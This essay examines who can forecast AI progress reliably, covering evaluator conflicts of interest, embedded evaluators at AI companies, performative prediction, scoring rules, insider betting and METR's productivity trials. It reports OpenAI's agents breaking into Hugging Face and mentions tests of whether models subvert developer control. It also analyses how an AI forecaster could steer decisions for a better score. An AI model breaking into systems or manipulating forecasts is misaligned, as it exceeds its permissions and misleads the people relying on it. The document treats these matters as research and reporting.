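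METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, have described that drawback themselves. They investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reports that the two groups had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Evaluators can have that worry without owning shares in the developer, and the two groups said it had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting their report.

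### Auditors, credit ratings and budgets

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to commission private audits of their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of them, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

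Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded by reducing their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

These are large effects, but the trial changed payment, selection and checking together, so it can't show which change mattered most. Under the old system, as in current AI evaluation, the company being examined picked its examiner. The trial's checking is harder to copy for forecasts. A second laboratory can rerun a benchmark, just as an inspector can remeasure a chimney, but nobody can check a forecast about a model that does not exist yet. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a market of auditors to assign among them, while there are few leading AI companies and few groups able to evaluate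 them.

Credit ratings are closer to AI forecasts, because a rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will fail to pay. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied how ratings depend on who pays for them. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so its rating of the same bond provides a comparison.

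While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. If AI developers behave the same way, a correction based on their routine forecasts will fail where readers most need it. However, this evidence compares the two agencies' ratings with each other, not with defaults, so S&P may have been too strict before 1974 rather than too generous afterwards.

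Default rates offer a way to check the ratings. Fortune (2011) describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 that compared bonds with the same grade. Among those rated "A", 0.49% of municipal bonds defaulted, compared with 1.83% of corporate bonds, 4.92% of financial companies' bonds and 27.2% of structured products (securities built from bundles of loans). An investor who expected A-rated structured products to be as safe as A-rated municipal bonds would have underestimated their risk more than fiftyfold. The fact that issuers paid for their ratings can't fully explain these differences, because corporate issuers paid too. Many structured products also failed in the same financial crisis, so their default rate partly reflects one large mistake about the housing market.

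Changing who pays does not necessarily remove the bias either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want to hold such bonds without setting aside the extra capital that regulators require for low-rated ones, and a better rating lets them. If insurers or large AI customers paid an evaluator, it might similarly lean towards what they wanted to hear.

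A government forecasting its own budget is much like a developer forecasting its own model. Both have the best information, an interest in good news and some power over the result. Across 24 countries, official budget forecasts were too optimistic by an average of 0.28% of national income one year ahead and 0.93% two years ahead. The larger bias at two years is a bad sign for anyone who relies on developers' long-range forecasts.

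Many countries have set up independent fiscal councils to prepare or check these forecasts. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found tentative evidence that countries with a council tended to have more accurate and possibly less optimistic forecasts. The councils may not be the cause, because a government that already wants honest forecasts is probably more willing to create one. Independence from the government also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Fiscal deficit forecasts in Europe* (2021) found that forecasts from the IMF, the European Commission and the OECD were still too optimistic about Portugal and Spain five years after the eurozone debt crisis.

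### Two benchmarks

The AI industry has no experiment like the one in Gujarat, but two benchmarks show how a developer's interest can affect a test without anyone falsifying a score.

OpenAI paid for the original problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. It owned them and could see most of the solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this until around December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on the benchmark, which nearly every earlier model had failed. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back as a check.

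In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and got about 10%. To explain the gap, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better test set-up, and noted that the two organisations had used different selections of problems. There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and controlled the questions and, for a time, the disclosure of its involvement, so outsiders who read the 25% figure in December could not rule out such training.

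The other benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the software that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the higher score.

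Both scores are genuine. A buyer comparing Astra with a rival's model needs the lower one, while a customer who will use OpenAI's memory features may learn more from the higher one. OpenAI itself writes that this surrounding software, or "harness", can change how well a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes.

The choice of harness can determine whether a forecast is too high or too low. A predicted score of 80% would have been 17 points too high by ARC Prize's preferred figure and 20 points too low by OpenAI's. A company that can choose the test conditions after seeing the results can therefore make its own forecast look cautious or a critic's look wrong. Forecasters can easily prevent this by naming the harness in the forecast.

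Both cases concern measurements. Published forecasts of the same result by a developer and an outside evaluator would be better evidence, but there do not seem to be any. In the nearest case, METR and Anthropic disagreed about the present, over whether the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. More access might not have produced agreement. METR says that in its later study inside Anthropic, much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together.

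### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their main findings without editorial control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised them "employee-like access". If such an arrangement worked, the same predictor could have inside access and no interest in the answer.

Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic disputes this as a description of all its discussions. By 15 October it had agreed to let METR publish without a veto, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations,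 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Questions | METR controls its methods and criteria | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope first |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, without customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, data and records, with no access to internal Slack messages |
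| Publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential material, with further limits for some assessors |
| Staff | METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic | Rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods |

Anthropic's agreement with METR does well on access and publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially. METR is well placed to meet that condition because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, although its independence also depends on who made those commitments.

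According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic defends the arrangement by comparing it to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. The company is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit in that tier that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Even if SecureBio's staff are honest, they are writing about a company that will soon decide how much they may see and publish.

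Payment is also a problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that when Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said pooled or government funding would be better. A pool would bring AI evaluation closer to the system that worked in Gujarat, especially if whoever ran the pool also assigned the evaluators.

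OpenAI's agreements give less access than Altman promised. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce has only six weeks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a study of one large reinforcement learning run, which is narrower than what it had proposed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask for more names and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

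OpenAI employees often know where the company's own tests are weak, but Apollo can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the conditions of Apollo's work essential.

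Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that these rules make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information with outside safety researchers. The three have a grievance, so their account needs the same caution as the company's. But the dismissals could make remaining employees more careful about what they tell an assessor, whether or not they believe the researchers' account.

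Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements and considers the four organisations good choices. He is less sure about Goodfire's role, which looks to him much like contract work for OpenAI. The work's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by developers. Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI, including one that strong evaluations do not lead models to subvert their developers' control. This format is useful for judging a predictor because a specific claim can turn out to be wrong. But if the developer words the claims, it can leave out those it expects to fail.

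### Rules for everyone

These agreements bind only the companies that sign them. In late September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to independent evaluation. The accord is one page long and, as Reuters notes, does not specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could therefore keep its promise even if it chose and paid the evaluator and edited the evaluator's report. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

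The closest thing to a common standard is an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October. It says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and be allowed to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Anthropic's right to approve SecureBio's reports does not meet the condition on editorial control.

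The letter's conditions on independence still allow a company to choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. Gujarat's auditors reported falsely even though their fees didn't depend on the result, because they relied on the plants for their next contract. An AI evaluator with few possible clients could be in the same position.

Legislators could stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, went part of the way. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Such rules can exclude unqualified auditors, but a company might still pick the most lenient one on the list. Random assignment would prevent that. In late November 2026, none of the evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI had been randomly assigned, and OpenAI was still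 telling reporters that no standards for embedded evaluation existed.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A developer, an evaluator inside the company and an evaluator without access could all forecast the same test results, and a neutral body could hold the forecasts until the results were in. Comparing the two evaluators' accuracy would show roughly how much access helps. Comparing the developer's bias with the inside evaluator's would show the effect of having a stake in the answer more clearly than existing evidence does, because both would have seen much the same records. The second comparison would understate that effect if the inside evaluator also softened its forecasts to keep its access.

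METR could start at Anthropic, which has already shown it internal forecasts of a future model's results. One model would be too few to reveal a bias of a few points, but if several companies took part for two or three years, the forecasts might cover enough separate models.

The developers would have a strong case if their forecasts, corrected for their earlier bias, were more accurate than those of both evaluators. The test would have to include results that could delay a launch, since S&P raised its ratings only where it had the most to gain.

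## Predictors who can change the outcome

A forecaster with no money at stake can still have a reason to mislead. If people act on its forecasts, it may be able to improve its score by changing what happens. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

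Predictions about AI can often affect the outcome. A developer that has forecast a score of 80% on a benchmark can train its model on similar problems until it reaches that score, and one that has predicted a June release can release in June whether or not the model is ready. If an evaluator predicts that a model will leak private data, the developer may add a safeguard that prevents the leak, making the prediction wrong. A company choosing between two AI systems will probably buy the one forecast to perform better, and it will then never learn how the other would have done.

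### Forecasts that people respond to

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's first example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default even more likely than the bank estimated.

To judge such a forecast, one has to compare it with what happens after people have responded to it. Suppose the chance that a developer meets a deadline is 60% plus a fifth of whatever probability a well-known forecaster publishes, because staff work harder towards a date that the public expects. If she says 70%, the chance becomes 60% + 14% = 74%. If she corrects her forecast to 74%, the chance becomes 74.8%. Further corrections bring her to 75%, which produces a chance of exactly 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call a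 forecast like this performatively stable. (The numbers here fit a coin-tossing example in their paper.)

The stable forecast is accurate, but it doesn't get the best score. At 75% her expected Brier score is 0.188. If she says 83%, the chance rises to about 77% and her expected score improves to 0.183. Her forecast is then almost 7 points too high, but her score improves because she has made the event more certain and therefore easier to predict.

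In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never one the forecaster would still believe after publishing it. For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit, but no scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible answers.

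Even a forecast that stays accurate can do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be exactly right. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so a system judged by that score has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise warns that stability can be a meaningless guarantee when forecasts are self-fulfilling.

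*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and later looks wrong because the measures worked. In some cases, no single forecast can be right. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of leaking data without a safeguard and a 1% chance with it, and its developer will add the safeguard only if the forecast exceeds 15%. Any forecast above 15% then lowers the chance to 1%, and any other forecast leaves it at 20%. An evaluator can solve this by forecasting the chance both with and without the safeguard, but only the forecast for the option the developer chooses can be tested.

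### When the forecast decides

Untested forecasts give the forecaster room to mislead. Suppose a company must choose between two AI systems for a job. System A would succeed with probability 0.6 and system B with probability 0.1, and the forecaster knows this. The company buys the system with the higher forecast, then scores the forecaster on how that system does:

| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | System bought | Expected Brier score | Chance of success |
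|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.24 | 60% |
| Misleading | 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.09 | 10% |

The forecaster gets a much better score by talking the company out of the better system. Nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false, because the company never runs A. The forecast for B was honest, so over many such decisions the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated.

An AI forecaster could learn to influence the outcomes it predicts without anyone intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this might happen. For example, if developers keep whichever version of a forecasting system scores best, they may select one that steers its users towards predictable options. Changing the scoring formula doesn't solve the problem. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that if the decider always takes the option with the best forecast, no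 scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the forecaster is honest about the best option.

The same problem affects decisions about safety. If an evaluator says a model is too dangerous to release and the developer agrees, nobody will see how the model would have behaved with the public. An evaluator judged only on visible errors therefore has a reason to warn too often. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up the chance to check its judgement by seeing how an October release went.

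### Remedies and what they require

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) says the failure arises when the decider always follows the advice and only the chosen option's outcome becomes known. Each remedy changes one of these conditions or what the forecaster is rewarded for.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, have the decider choose partly at random. Every option must have some chance, and the decider divides the forecaster's penalty by the chance of the option taken. Suppose the company buys the higher-rated system 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An honest forecaster then expects a penalty of

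0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.33

Forecasting 0.05 for A would raise the expected penalty to 0.63, because the company would still buy A one time in ten and the penalty for that false forecast would be multiplied by ten. Chen and colleagues compare the decider to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students have to prepare for all of them.

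To get this honesty, the company must sometimes buy the worse system, which lowers its chance of success from 60% to 55%. It could buy the lower-rated system only one time in 1,000, but the penalty would then be multiplied by 1,000 each time it did, and the scores would take a very long time to average out. Random choice suits a firm that sends thousands of small tasks to different AI systems, but not a decision about releasing a dangerous model, because nobody should release one even occasionally just to keep the evaluators honest.

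Another approach is to give the forecaster a share in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show how this can produce an honest recommendation. If the forecaster receives $1 when the purchased system succeeds, it expects 60 cents from recommending A and 10 cents from recommending B. The company can also learn the 60-cent figure by offering more shares at rising prices and seeing where the forecaster stops buying.

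But this method can reveal only the expected value of the recommended option. Rewarding the predictor for further details, such as the chance of a particular accident, would again encourage it to favour options that are easy to predict. The decider also has to put a value on every outcome. A developer already has something like a share in its own launch, but only in the company's profits. A regulator that wanted to align the developer's interest with the public's would also have to put a price on the harms.

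Hudson's own remedy is to make forecasters compete. The company asks at least two forecasters, buys the system that receives the highest forecast from any of them, and pays each forecaster according to how far it beats the others. If one forecaster gives A 0.05 and the other gives it 0.60, the company still buys A, and the first forecaster's expected score is worse by 0.30. Neither forecaster would gain by steering the company towards a more predictable system, because the rival's task would become equally easy.

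Hudson's main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments use a toy environment. Real AI forecasters often make the same mistakes, as the coding agents did when they predicted their own success. If both forecasters sincerely but wrongly put A at 0.05, the company will buy B and never discover the error.

For AI, the most practical remedy is probably to score forecasts on something the decider will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) develops this idea. The company could try both systems on a sample of its work and score the forecasters on those results before it buys either. A developer could do the same with a small trial before deciding on a full release. But the trial has to resemble real use closely enough to be informative, and a trial of a dangerous model can itself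 cause harm.

None of these methods removes a forecaster's outside interest in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts with such an interest. One solution is to compensate them for what they lose by forecasting honestly, but the decision-maker must know how much that is. If an honest forecast would delay an AI developer's launch, the compensation could be enormous.

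### Company targets as forecasts

In October 2025 OpenAI said it expected to have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI calls the intern-level system a goal, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had reached that goal "according to our measurements".

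OpenAI controlled almost everything that determined whether this forecast came true. It decided how much computing power and staff time to give the project, what would count as an intern, how to measure success and when to announce it. In March, Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the goal as an "autonomous" intern. In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take an experienced researcher several days.

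The difference in wording matters because the agents still needed a lot of help. By OpenAI's own figures, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with an intern who works under supervision, but such a system is hard to call autonomous. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it as a layer of agents that do limited pieces of work after people decide what needs doing. Outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's success came from foresight, effort or a convenient definition.

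A company's control over its schedule is a good reason to believe its dates. If it promises a product in September and delivers it, customers who planned on September are well served, even though the company made its own prediction come true. Control is a weaker reason to believe a company's predictions about abilities, because it can train a model to do well on its chosen measure without producing the ability that customers expect.

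The March 2028 target may be hard to judge even if OpenAI misses it. The company says it will slow or stop development if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and it paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A missed date could therefore reflect caution rather than poor forecasting. OpenAI could make the target much easier to check by publishing the test tasks, the required success rate and how much human help it will allow, and by letting an outside body grade the results. It could also state how likely it is to meet the date if it doesn't have to pause for safety.

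### Bets by people who know or decide

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Some of these contracts are on AI companies' releases. Suppose a contract on a release by 30 June costs 20 cents. An engineer who knows that the launch is planned for 25 June can expect to profit by buying it, and her purchases raise the price, which makes the forecast more accurate. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi have courted insiders for this kind of "signal".

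The executive who sets the date can do more damage. If the contract costs 90 cents, he can bet against the release for 10 cents, delay it by a week and collect $1. His bets also push the price towards what happens, so the market becomes more accurate even though he has changed the outcome to make money.

Most documented cases involve people who allegedly knew the outcome rather than people who determined it. OpenAI dismissed an employee who, according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, its head of applications, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED's report, OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades. It is therefore unclear whether the bets concerned a model release or whether the employee could influence the result.

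More is known about a case at Google. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* reports that he allegedly looked up the unpublished results of Google's annual list of popular searches, risked about $2.7 million on roughly 25 outcomes that the market considered unlikely, and made about $1.2 million. Google told Axios that every employee could use the tool he used (*Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, 2026). If so, a company can't prevent such bets by watching only its senior staff.

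Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier, was the person closest to controlling an outcome. Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal* reports that he allegedly made more than $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would be removed, shortly before Van Dyke's own unit captured him. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty.

Companies and exchanges have responded mainly by enforcing rules against using confidential information. OpenAI's policies forbid employees to use such information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, and Google placed Spagnuolo on leave for breaching its policies. Kalshi fined a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*). The editor had traded about $4,000 on markets related to MrBeast's videos with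 "near-perfect" success and later lost the job (Pollard, 2026).

The criminal cases also rest on the misuse of secrets. According to National Law Review, they do not settle whether a confidentiality agreement alone is enough to make someone liable, or whether prosecutors must prove that the trader knew the information was confidential. Popular Information points out a larger gap, which is that some people can control the answer to a question without having a duty to anyone to keep it secret. Its example is an online influencer who can decide when to announce a pregnancy while others bet on the date.

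An AI company that bet on its own release date might fall into the same gap, because it would be trading on its own secret. Laws against market manipulation might still apply, but none of these cases tested that. Barring everyone at the company from trading would keep some accurate information out of the price, but it would also remove a reason to change the release date. An exchange that wanted to admit only employees who know the date but can't change it would have to find out which employees can.

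## Fitted models against human judgement, for near and distant questions

Forecasters with no stake in an outcome and no power over it can still disagree about method. Some trust explicit formulas, because a person may judge the same evidence differently on different days. Others trust human judgement, because AI systems keep moving beyond the results that a formula could have been fitted to.

Inconsistency worsens an expert's Brier score even when her forecasts are right on average. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing a test, and she says 60% half the time and 80% the other half. Her expected score is 0.22, while a formula that always says 70% gets 0.21. If she instead says 50% and 90% equally often, her expected score is 0.25, the same as for someone who says 50% every time.

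The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started the modern debate, also gave the best-known example in favour of human judgement. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema this week because he goes every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. In AI, a new training method might be a similar exception, but forecasters may also see exceptions where there are none.

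### Clinicians, gamblers and simple formulas

Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or other fixed rule. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. The experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

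Human judgement has done better against fitted models in medical diagnosis. The few direct comparisons rarely found a diagnostic rule better than doctors, and the two often differed mainly in how much evidence they required before calling a patient ill.

These results carry over to AI only where the cases resemble one another. A hospital sees thousands of patients with the same complaint, and human bodies work much as they did ten years ago. Predicting single answers from one language model is similar, but someone predicting next year's best model has only a few dozen earlier models to go on, and the methods for building them have changed.

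Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, gave human judgement a better chance by comparing formulas with betting markets, where the well-informed can bet more. The bets on sport were in real money and those on films in play money. For American football, their formula was

P(home team wins) = 0.58 + (R_home − R_away)/2

Here 0.58 is how often home teams win, and each R is the share of its last 16 games that a team has won. A home team that won 75% of them and faces one that won 50% has a 70.5% chance. For films, the formula used the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before opening. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error of each method:

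| Prediction | Same forecast every time | Simple formula | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final margin in football, in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Probability that the home team wins at baseball | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| A film's opening revenue, on a logarithmic scale | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The markets beat the formulas by 3% in football and 6% in films. Goel and colleagues doubt that differences this small matter for most business or policy decisions, but they acknowledge that markets can react faster. When Colin Powell scheduled a press conference during the 1996 presidential race, the price of a bet on his nomination collapsed within minutes.

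In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that 3% looks small only because sports leagues work hard to keep games unpredictable. Knowing how good the two teams are reduces the error in football by 0.8 points, and all the other information reflected in the market reduces it by another 0.4. He adds that professional forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, while the sports markets beat it by only 0.04.

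Alexander is right about the scale, but his comparison with Metaculus does not include a formula, so it cannot show how much of the 0.13 comes from judgement. Markets are not pure judgement either, because gamblers can use formulas. Goel and colleagues measured how much all other knowledge adds to predictions based on two or three well-chosen numbers, and found that it added a little on the subjects they studied.

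### METR's trial with programmers

Controlled experiments have rarely tested predictions about AI that many people made with confidence. The best documented case is a trial that METR ran in early 2025 to find out how much faster AI tools make skilled programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in detail.

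Sixteen developers took part, all working on large, mature open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to) to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. If it was, the developer could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, recorded their screens and compared the working times they reported for 246 tasks.

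Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not appear to help merely by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. METR also described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction. The last column applies each answer to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Change in working time | Time with AI |
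|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from +2% to +39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the lower end is far from every forecast. A prediction of no effect would have missed by 19 percentage points, while the developers missed by 43 and the experts by 57 or 58.

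The developers had a fair idea which tasks would be long. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and weeks of using the tools hardly changed their minds. One likely reason is that a developer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, or the reverse.

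Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of those suggestions. Becker and colleagues stress that the slowdown might therefore not occur in a small or unfamiliar project. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible.

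This evidence counts against human judgement, but it gives little support to fitted models. Earlier experiments had found programmers 21% and 56% faster on artificial tasks, so a formula fitted to those results would also have predicted a speed-up. Those experiments used the wrong kind of task, and it took a new measurement to show how much that mattered.

### What METR found later

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that this time AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

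The difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because a coin flip might require them to do those tasks without it, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably deterred others from taking part. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would then save 20% of the total time, but if the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Withheld tasks may have affected the first trial too. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

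*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the second trial, estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks for which the developers had predicted a substantial saving. If that difference is real, developers can tell which tasks suit AI even when they misjudge how much it helps.

With the experiment failing, METR (2026) went back to asking people, and surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, which METR considers more relevant, respondents gave median gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower figures than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published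 work of two of them, and was confident both had overstated their gains.

An explicit model has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that code is no wordier than before and that each line is worth as much, which the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt. Developers in that trial produced 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, although they finished more slowly.

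### People and trend lines on the same questions

Individual forecasters failed to beat the trend in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but it covered many subjects besides AI.

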